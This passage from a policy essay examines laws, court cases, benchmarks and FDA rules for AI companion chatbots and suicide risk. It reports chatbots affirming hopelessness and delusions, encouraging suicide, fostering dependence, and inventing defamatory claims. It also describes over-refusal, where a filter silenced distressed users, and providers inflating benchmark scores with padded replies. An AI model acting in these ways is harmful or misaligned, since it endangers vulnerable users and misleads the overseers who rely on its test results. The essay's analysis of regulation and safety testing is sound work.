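Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to comply, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Suppose a provider knows that a user is 15 and omits 200 reminders over a year. If a court counted each omission separately, the user could claim $200,000 without proving the size of any loss. But the user would still have to prove that the missing reminders caused an injury, which is difficult if reminders make little difference. The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are unlikely to benefit from the statute, since both boys died before it took effect.

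### New York's rule for every user

New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires providers of AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human when an interaction begins and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Unlike California's reminders, these notices go to adults as well as children.

Only New York's attorney general can seek penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes. The maximum is $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. A provider that ignored the rule for a year could therefore owe about $5.5 million, however many users it had. That is more than Character.AI ever earned in a month, but it would be negligible for OpenAI.

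Judging by OpenAI's figures for teenagers, few conversations last long enough to trigger a three-hourly reminder. Those few may well involve the users who most need help, but someone who talks for two hours every morning and two hours every night would never see one.

### Adam's Law

California has already replaced part of SB 243 with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The new law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

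The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's special duties to minors, including the reminder every three hours. Providers must now either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child, so they can no longer avoid duties to children by not knowing a user's age. They must still tell a child, in suitable language, that the chatbot is an AI, and repeat this periodically during long conversations, though the law sets no interval. By default, the law also limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a child could reach a three-hour reminder only if a parent raised those limits.

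| | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must get an AI notice | Anyone who could reasonably be misled, and every known minor | Every child, or every user if the provider does not determine ages | Every user |
| When it must reappear | Every three hours, for known minors | "Periodically" in long conversations | Every three hours |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | The attorney general |
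| Money at stake | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | A child's actual losses, and penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation | Up to $15,000 a day |

SB 243's duties to minors end on 1 January 2027, but most of the new statute's duties do not start until 1 July. For those six months, it appears that neither statute will require break reminders for children in California.

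Adam's Law also requires disclosure to parents. A provider that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm has two options. It can alert a linked parent, or it can connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that the provider will have to alert parents, which omits the second option. If the provider knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. These duties may help a later lawsuit more than any on-screen notice, because the parents would learn that there are conversations to ask for.

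A bill before the New York State Senate in 2026 would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

### Does it help to know that it is a machine?

The New York legislator Alex Bores explained the theory behind the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said people know they are using an AI but start to treat it as a human, and a reminder "interrupts that process" before they become attached.

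A notice that a chatbot is not human could help users who believe a character's claim to be a real person. But many of the harms in the lawsuits involve other beliefs. Such a notice from ChatGPT would not have contradicted Stein-Erik Soelberg's alleged belief that he had computer chips in his brain.

The best experiment on AI labels, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), tested whether labels make messages less persuasive. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a short message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated all the messages. Participants were randomly told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. They rated their support for the policy from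 0 to 100 before and after reading.

Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it made almost no difference to how much their support changed. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label might have reduced the effect by a point or two, but a large reduction is unlikely. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

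Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several, including one in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, disclosure lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their intention to use its advice. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since people can rate a message lower and still be persuaded by it. The review also describes experiments in which disclosure did little to weaken messages tailored to the reader's personality, which matters for companion chatbots because they tailor every reply.

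All of this evidence is indirect. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have strong views, and each participant read one message from a source described as an expert, not one they had confided in for months. Their experiment undermines the assumption that people discount messages they know come from a machine, but it cannot show whether reminding users that a chatbot is a machine weakens their attachment to it.

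### Can a reminder do harm?

Two states have required companion apps to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, but no published experiment appears to have tested mandatory reminders in such an app. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises their argument in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

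Studies show that people in relationships with chatbots know that their companion is not human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. Since confiding in someone increases closeness, reminding users that a chatbot is not human could even strengthen their attachment.

The researchers also fear that reminders could distress people who are already isolated. A lonely user may draw comfort from a companion chatbot and be sad that it is not real, and the reminder brings back that sadness without offering other company. They warn that in extreme cases a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, and they cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed such a wish.

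The argument that knowing one is talking to a chatbot does not prevent attachment is convincing, but studies of people who are already attached cannot show how many others stayed detached because they remembered what they were talking to. The argument that reminders cause harm is more speculative. One user's final message shows that a person can wish to join a chatbot, but it does not show that a reminder caused the wish.

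Even so, the possibility of harm is a good reason to question a fixed timer. A reminder after three hours of help with a spreadsheet is harmless, but the same reminder could arrive just after a user has written that nobody else cares about them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders, when to pause them and, according to Michigan State University (2026), what wording works best. A large provider could test this fairly easily by randomly varying the timing and wording among millions of adult users. Adam's Law doesn't fix an interval, so the timing could be improved in light of the results, whereas New York's law requires the same notice at the three-hour limit whatever the research finds.

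### The general case against mandated disclosure

Doubts about disclosure rules long predate chatbots. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure rarely works, in fields from mortgages to medical consent. For it to work, legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each notice also competes with all the others that people see, so even a good one may go unread.

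An AI notice can be a single sentence, so it avoids the usual problem of disclosures being too long to read, but users can do little with the information. A user who already knows that the companion is an AI learns nothing new from the notice and has no better companion to choose, whereas a borrower who learns the true cost of a loan can choose a cheaper one.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain that legislators keep passing these rules because disclosure looks cheap and seems to leave everyone free to choose, so it meets less resistance than a rule about the product itself. SB 243 followed this pattern. In July 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill still required regular third-party audits with published summaries and restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can keep people using an app. Technology trade groups opposed the bill. The final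 statute contains neither measure, and the bill lost some of its supporters over changes that included replacing the audits with self-reporting, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

### What can an official do with a report?

Much of this criticism does not apply to reports made to officials. Officials are paid to read these reports, even long and technical ones, and can compare companies, which no user has the time or data to do.

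SB 243 makes poor use of these advantages. The Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data it receives, but the statute gives it no power to order a change or impose a penalty.

The main figure in the reports, the number of crisis referrals, will also be hard to interpret. In the earlier example of a crisis detector, the provider would report 114,100 referrals if each alarm displayed a hotline once. If the provider then made the detector less sensitive, so that it caught only half of the 15,000 users at risk and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, reported referrals would fall to about 17,500. The public might take this fall as good news, although the detector would now miss 7,500 people at risk instead of 750.

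The statute requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which should discourage the crudest detectors. But it does not require a company to report how many users it has, how often its detector is wrong or what happened after a referral. With that information, the office could tell whether a chatbot is safer or its detector is just less sensitive.

Adam's Law brings back the audits. An independent auditor must describe the company's safeguards for children and how the company tested them. The company then sends a summary to the attorney general, who can sue, and publishes a shorter version. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, but it remains confidential.

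The first audits of existing chatbots are not due until January 2029. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue was far below that threshold, so a company like it could avoid an audit for more than five years.

If a company publishes a description of a safeguard that does not work, a state can also use that description as evidence for a deception claim like those that nine states have brought against OpenAI. This risk should make companies more careful about what they promise, but it may also make them vague. Adam's Law allows this, since it requires only a "high-level description" of how a chatbot prevents harm.

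### Walters v. OpenAI: when a warning protects the company

A warning can change who bears the loss without changing anyone's behaviour. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a fictitious summary in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

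Riehl had received several warnings. OpenAI told the court that a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that ChatGPT had warned him that it could not access the internet and had a knowledge cutoff date. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and established within about 90 minutes that it had done so here.

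*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the decision. The warnings and OpenAI's work on reducing errors account for only two of them. The third was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage, and he was not entitled to any other kind of damages. On fault, he also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently and did not answer OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts as industry-leading.

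The judge counted the warnings among those efforts, so they also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. But OpenAI would have won without them, since Walters had no loss to compensate. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case is too weak to learn much from. He adds that "this litigation genre is moot" if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability.

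Walters had not seen the warnings in that conversation or agreed to OpenAI's terms for it. Both still counted against him because defamation depends on what the reader, Riehl, understood. A commentary from the think tank AEI (2025) approves of the result, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. It adds that if a journalist publishes a chatbot's falsehood, the victim will have a better chance of winning against the newspaper. In that case, the duty to check shifts from the company whose chatbot generated the falsehood to the person who repeated it.

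### Moffatt v. Air Canada: when the company must answer

A Canadian tribunal reached a different result when a customer had no reason to doubt the chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

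In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link in the chatbot's reply. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the second argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

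This was a small claims decision that binds no other court, and Air Canada defended itself badly. The airline referred to contract terms that might have limited its liability but never gave the tribunal a copy. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. It also did not learn how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been a much simpler system than ChatGPT.

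The two decisions come from different countries and areas of law, but they are compatible. Riehl distrusted the output, could check it and lost nothing, whereas Moffatt asked the company about its own policy, had no reason to distrust the answer and spent money because of it. A warning protects a company more when the user understands it and can act on it, so it should protect the company much less when the user is fourteen or in the middle of a delusion.

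A warning about inaccurate facts is also irrelevant when a chatbot encourages someone to die, because encouragement is not a factual claim that the user could check. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI might seem more relevant, and a provider could show jurors a log proving that it reminded the user every three hours, then ask them to assign part of the blame to the user for continuing. SB 243 does not forbid this argument, although under its terms its duties add to a provider's other legal duties. A provider could similarly use the notice about minors to argue that the parents should have kept their child off the app.

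The same log could hurt the provider. Its software has to time the conversation in order to send a reminder after three hours. If the provider has also acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, a family can ask why it reminded the user that the chatbot was a machine and then let the conversation continue.

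## Who can set a safety standard for open-ended conversation?

A safety standard requires the provider to make the chatbot itself work in a certain way, whereas a reminder only gives the user information. The standard applies whether or not the user reads anything. Legislatures, regulators, technical committees and industry groups all write safety standards, which take three forms. Compliance proves something different for each form.

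| Form | Example | What compliance proves |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The company must assess risks, name someone responsible and keep records | It has a system for managing risk |
| Required safeguard | The chatbot must check ages or refer users to a crisis line | The feature exists and works when someone tries it |
| Measured behaviour | The chatbot may fail in at most 1 of 1,000 test conversations | The tested version behaved acceptably on that test |

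The best-known process standards for AI date from 2023. An outside auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, after checking how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance without certification. Neither limits how often a chatbot may encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. A company could study the risk that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, decide to accept it, record the decision and still comply.

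Process standards can at least expose neglect that an auditor would notice without reading any conversations. For example, the companies behind two companion apps, Nomi and Chub AI, told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that they had no dedicated safety staff or moderators.

### What the American states prescribe

State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By spring, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and go well beyond the notices in California's SB 243. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) sets out their terms.

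| | Washington, HB 2225 | Oregon, SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to sustain a relationship over several conversations | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue |
| Self-harm | Detect it, refer the user to help, and block content that encourages or describes it. Eating disorders count | Detect it, refer the user to help, and do more if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts |
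| Forbidden with minors | Excessive praise meant to build attachment, romance, urging secrecy from parents, asking for gifts | Unpredictable rewards, simulated romance, simulated dependence on the user |
| When a minor wants to leave | No feigned distress or loneliness | No feigned distress or loneliness |
| Private lawsuits | Through the state's consumer protection law | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation |

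Oregon adopted the limit on unpredictable rewards that California dropped from SB 243. Both statutes regulate how a chatbot behaves over the course of a relationship, which a notice cannot do. But they mostly require "reasonable measures" to prevent the forbidden behaviour, and neither sets a maximum failure rate. A judge will have to decide when praise becomes excessive. Oregon's law relies on "clinical best practices" to determine what extra help a persistently suicidal user should get, so clinicians will in effect write that part of the standard.

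How a law defines the chatbots it covers matters as much as the duties it imposes. A general assistant that never asks an unprompted emotional question could fall outside Oregon's law, however much its users confide in it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed a bill to ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill then needed the governor's approval.

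### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Every chatbot provider would have to verify users' ages by a reliable method, and a birthdate typed in by the user would not count. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encourages suicide could face a criminal fine of up to $100,000.

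The bill does not appear to have become law, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act. The House passed its own competing package on children's online safety in June 2026, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes the differences between the two chambers. A Senate committee then advanced four more competing proposals, some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".

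### Australia's codes

Australia let the industry write the rules and gave a regulator the power to refuse them. Its codes on age-restricted material began to apply to companion chatbots on 9 March 2026, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). A companion chatbot that can generate sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to that material. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that the check can happen at login or when the user asks for the material.

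A company that disobeys an order to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), eSafety lists chatbots among its first enforcement priorities and says it will pursue systemic failures, not single incidents. The codes suit explicit images and instructions for self-harm, which a tester can recognise on sight. They are less suited to a chatbot that slowly persuades a lonely teenager that nobody else understands her, because no single message has to contain restricted material.

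### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to turn its general duties into detailed requirements. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and had still not finished in July 2026. The first draft to reach public consultation was a process standard for quality management. Even a complete set would cover only high-risk systems, a class that excludes most chatbots.

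Developers of the most capable models can also follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must assess risks including harmful manipulation, which the code describes mainly as the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. One user's growing delusion doesn't fit that description well. No European standard yet specifies how a chatbot should behave in a long conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality.

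### Can anyone measure behaviour?

Researchers have started to build the tests that such a standard would need. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots through their public interfaces. Most of the researchers work for IMDA, a Singapore government agency. A language model played six users, including teenagers and an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot, 960 in total. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour, such as affirming hopelessness or drawing the user away from other people.

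| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the last two is less certain, because chance could explain the difference between 20 and 12 conversations out of 120. The pass mark also matters, because Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the safest chatbots in the test, each showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations and would fail a standard that allowed none.

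The judging of the conversations is the weak point. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check GPT-5.4's judgments. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when users had a plan.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) checked its AI judges more thoroughly. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and edited a weighted list of things a good reply should do for each one. Three models judged the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. One of the three judges, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked last among the 25 models tested, but a panel of entirely different judges produced almost the same ranking.

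The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4% and Llama 4 Maverick met 41.2%. Most models avoided harmful statements and moralising but did worse at calming the user and giving specific help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help. This is less serious than it sounds, because only 5.5% of a sample of those conversations offered no route to a human.

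Delusions need a different test, and the most realistic is DelusionEval, which replays real transcripts. When models were given up to 20 messages of history, Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour in 15.6% of scored replies from GPT-5.4 and 64.1% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 32.3%, well below that of its successor, GPT-4o, so newer models were not always safer.

### From twenty turns to several months

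None of these scores can yet predict what happens over months. Most of the clinicians' conversations in DistressBench have three user messages or fewer, and Liao and colleagues stopped at 20 turns. The chats behind DelusionEval average more than 20,000 messages per person, but even the test's extended histories cover only a tiny part of an exchange that long.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* tested 15 models over a more realistic period, sending each the same script, one message a day for 30 days, as a fictional user slid into psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the messages as a possible mental health problem by day 3, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently by day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. However, the study ran only one conversation per model,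 and a heavy user may send more than 30 messages in an evening.

Simulated users could also make test results too optimistic. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared them with real people in ordinary task-focused chats and found that they miss much of the friction real people bring. Human experts can be unreliable too. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label conversations turn by turn, the clinicians' agreement was barely better than chance. The researchers therefore abandoned their attempt to measure how safety declines as a conversation goes on, a measurement that a standard for long conversations needs.

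Short tests are therefore better at showing that a chatbot is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user within 20 turns is unsafe however it behaves later, but good behavior over 20 turns is little evidence of how it will behave on the thousandth. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with harm to real people.

### What 1 in 10,000 means for a country

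Suppose, for illustration, that a standard allowed a chatbot to fail in 1 of every 10,000 high-risk conversations. Suppose also that a country has 100 million weekly users, and that 0.15% of them, OpenAI's estimate of the share who show signs of suicidal planning, have one high-risk conversation a week. That makes 150,000 such conversations a week, or 7.8 million a year.

| Failure rate | Failures per year | Test conversations needed, with no failures |
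|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,800 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 780 | 30,000 |

The last column shows roughly how many conversations in a row a chatbot must handle without failing before a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than the one listed. Liao and colleagues held 120 conversations with each chatbot. A chatbot that passed all 120 could still have a failure rate of 2.5%, which would mean 195,000 failures a year in this country.

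Failures here are dangerous replies, most of which would not lead to a death. But the risk adds up for the people who rely on the chatbot most. Someone who has a high-risk conversation every day for six months would face about a 1.8% chance of at least one failure, even if the failure rate stayed at 1 in 10,000 as the conversations grew longer.

An automated judge used to detect such rare failures can raise more false alarms than it finds real cases, as a crisis detector can. Clinicians could recheck every conversation it flagged, but they could not read the rest of the 30,000 to check for missed failures.

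### The case for standards

Unlike a family's lawsuit, a standard can apply before anyone is hurt. It gives engineers requirements they can check, which "reasonable care" does not. It also binds every competitor, so a careful company does not lose users to a rival whose chatbot flatters them more.

The test results strengthen this case by showing what is already possible. In DistressBench, the best model met 74.6% of the criteria for calming a user, compared with 46.0% for the median model. A regulator could set its minimum near what the best chatbots on the market achieve and raise it as they improve, without having to predict future capabilities.

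### Objections and replies

Companies may train their chatbots to pass the test without making them safer. On DistressBench, for example, longer replies tended to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote the longest replies and ranked first, but it fell to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. A provider could raise its score by adding standard advice to every answer, which might overwhelm a person in crisis. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations secret to make this harder. The Singapore study needed no help from the companies, so a regulator can also test chatbots unannounced.

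Industry may also control the standard, because large companies can afford to send experts to every committee and know their products better than any official does. Industry drafting is much less dangerous when somebody else can reject the draft, as in Australia. The regulator there, eSafety, found that the industry's early drafts put most of the responsibility on parents and did too little about chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children. The industry had to revise the drafts before eSafety would register them.

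Standards also become outdated quickly. Liao and colleagues ran their test between May and July 2026, and companies have since replaced several of the models. A rule about a specific technique could be obsolete before it takes effect, but a rule about results, such as a maximum failure rate, can still apply after a model is replaced if the provider must repeat the test at every major update. Someone also has to pay to maintain the test, which will need new conversations as users and chatbots change.

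Another danger is that providers will avoid risk by making their chatbots refuse to talk. In DistressBench, one model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. The filter was also badly targeted, silencing 34.2% of conversations in which a user was growing more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted only harmful statements would score each silence as a success, but Rein and colleagues scored it zero. The risk of over-refusal does not justify giving up on measurement, but it is a good reason to measure helpful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour.

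Age checks require a provider to check adults as well as children, a problem that better testing cannot solve. Some people confide in a chatbot because it feels private, and a leak that linked a user's passport scan to their messages about suicidal thoughts would be very damaging. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, considers age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to another federal bill on behalf of families who would make different choices.

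Australia's codes limit the privacy users lose to age checks in two ways. They do not require government identification, so a provider can choose another method, such as estimating age from a photograph. A provider can also skip the check if its companion chatbot does not generate the restricted material for anyone. California's Adam's Law similarly lets a provider treat every user as a child. Adults then keep their privacy but get a more restricted chatbot.

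The loss of privacy would be easier to justify if age checks protected most of the people at risk. Zane Shamblin and Stein-Erik Soelberg were adults, so Washington's ban on excessive praise and Oregon's ban on unpredictable rewards, which apply only to minors, would not have covered them.

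## Can a chatbot be licensed?

A provider can usually launch a chatbot first and show later that it meets a safety standard. Under a licensing requirement, the provider must get an official's approval before launch. The official may examine a product (such as a heart valve), a person who performs a service (such as a psychotherapist) or a company (such as a bank).

The United States already licenses medical products and therapists, and both systems apply to a few chatbots. It does not license AI companies, although the head of OpenAI once asked Congress to start.

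### How software becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the sale of medical devices. Software is a device if the people responsible for it intend it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale. For the others, FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) sets out three routes:

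- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The maker must prove from scratch that the device is safe and effective.
- Premarket notification, known as 510(k), is for low to moderate risk. The maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.
- De Novo classification is for low to moderate risk devices that have no equivalent on the market.

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Most need a prescription, and each treats or assesses a specific condition, such as insomnia. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, but none with generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

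At least one AI therapy service nevertheless operates with the FDA's knowledge. A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### Why ChatGPT escapes review

Because the definition of a device depends on intended use, a company can often keep its product from counting as one by describing it carefully. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, lets companies market a product for managing stress without review. A product marketed as helping to treat an anxiety disorder falls outside that policy. A company may even mention anxiety if its app only tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety." Two apps could therefore run on the same model and hold the same conversations,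 but only the one advertised as helping to treat a disorder would need FDA's permission.

ChatGPT isn't sold as a treatment for anything, so using it as a therapist does not make it a medical device. *Managing vulnerability*, a paper on young adults with chronic illnesses, calls the wellness label a loophole that lets many developers evade liability. It also reports support for classifying companion chatbots as medical devices.

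The FDA may have more power over chatbots than it has used. Under the federal rule on intended use (eCFR), a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can be evidence of what it intends. The rule's exception covers only authorised or exempt devices that health care providers use in a new way. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it cannot claim to be unaware that suicidal people confide in ChatGPT.

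Still, a company's knowledge of how people use its product is only one piece of evidence. If it were enough, a search engine would be a medical device whenever its owner knew that people used it to look up their symptoms. The FDA has not applied the argument from knowledge to general chatbots, and MedTech Dive describes them as outside the agency's purview.

The wellness guidance also covers only low-risk products. A product is not low-risk if its technology may endanger people unless specific controls apply. A chatbot that can encourage suicide seems to fit that description, but the FDA's examples are lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain. Congress has also excluded healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device based on its purpose, so a court might not let the FDA rely on risk.

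### What the FDA's advisers would accept

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw benefits, especially for patients in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first and agree a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also wanted trials to count the danger signs the chatbot missed, and doubted that patients on a waiting list would make a good comparison group.

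This last point matters because the best-known trial, of Dartmouth College's chatbot Therabot, compared it with a waiting list. Its lead researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, told the committee that symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders had improved strongly, and that his team had monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. The trial therefore tested a chatbot closely supervised by people, which is not what a company would sell to millions of users.

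The FDA then extended its hypothetical product. In the first version, patients who already had a diagnosis could buy it without a prescription. In the next, it diagnosed depression by itself. In the last, it diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness in people who had not seen a doctor. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee thought the risk grew with each extension. Members did not believe that current AI could reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent, and they were even more cautious about its use with children.

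Even the most ambitious version had a narrower purpose than ChatGPT, which can discuss subjects as different as sadness and tax in the same conversation. The committee's chair had said at the start of the meeting that it would not cover broadly available tools.

### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

One speaker, the psychologist Patricia Arean, suggested overseeing chatbots the way professions credential clinicians. The idea resurfaced in August 2026 in a discussion paper that the FDA says is not guidance. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes a "competency-based approach" in which a device would first pass benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical settings. The pass mark might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of the median clinician. The choice would matter a great deal, because half of practising clinicians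 perform no better than the median.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that it has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that the paper never explains how a developer should set requirements for a device whose outputs vary, which should come before any discussion of tests.

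The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices changes nothing yet for general chatbots. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The FDA's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

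The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, including one from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated regulatory system could delay patients' access and discourage investment, and asks the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device. Granting that request would preserve the gap that keeps ChatGPT outside the agency's device rules.

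### Three state laws on AI therapy

States license the people who practise therapy, and in 2025 three of them extended their rules to AI.

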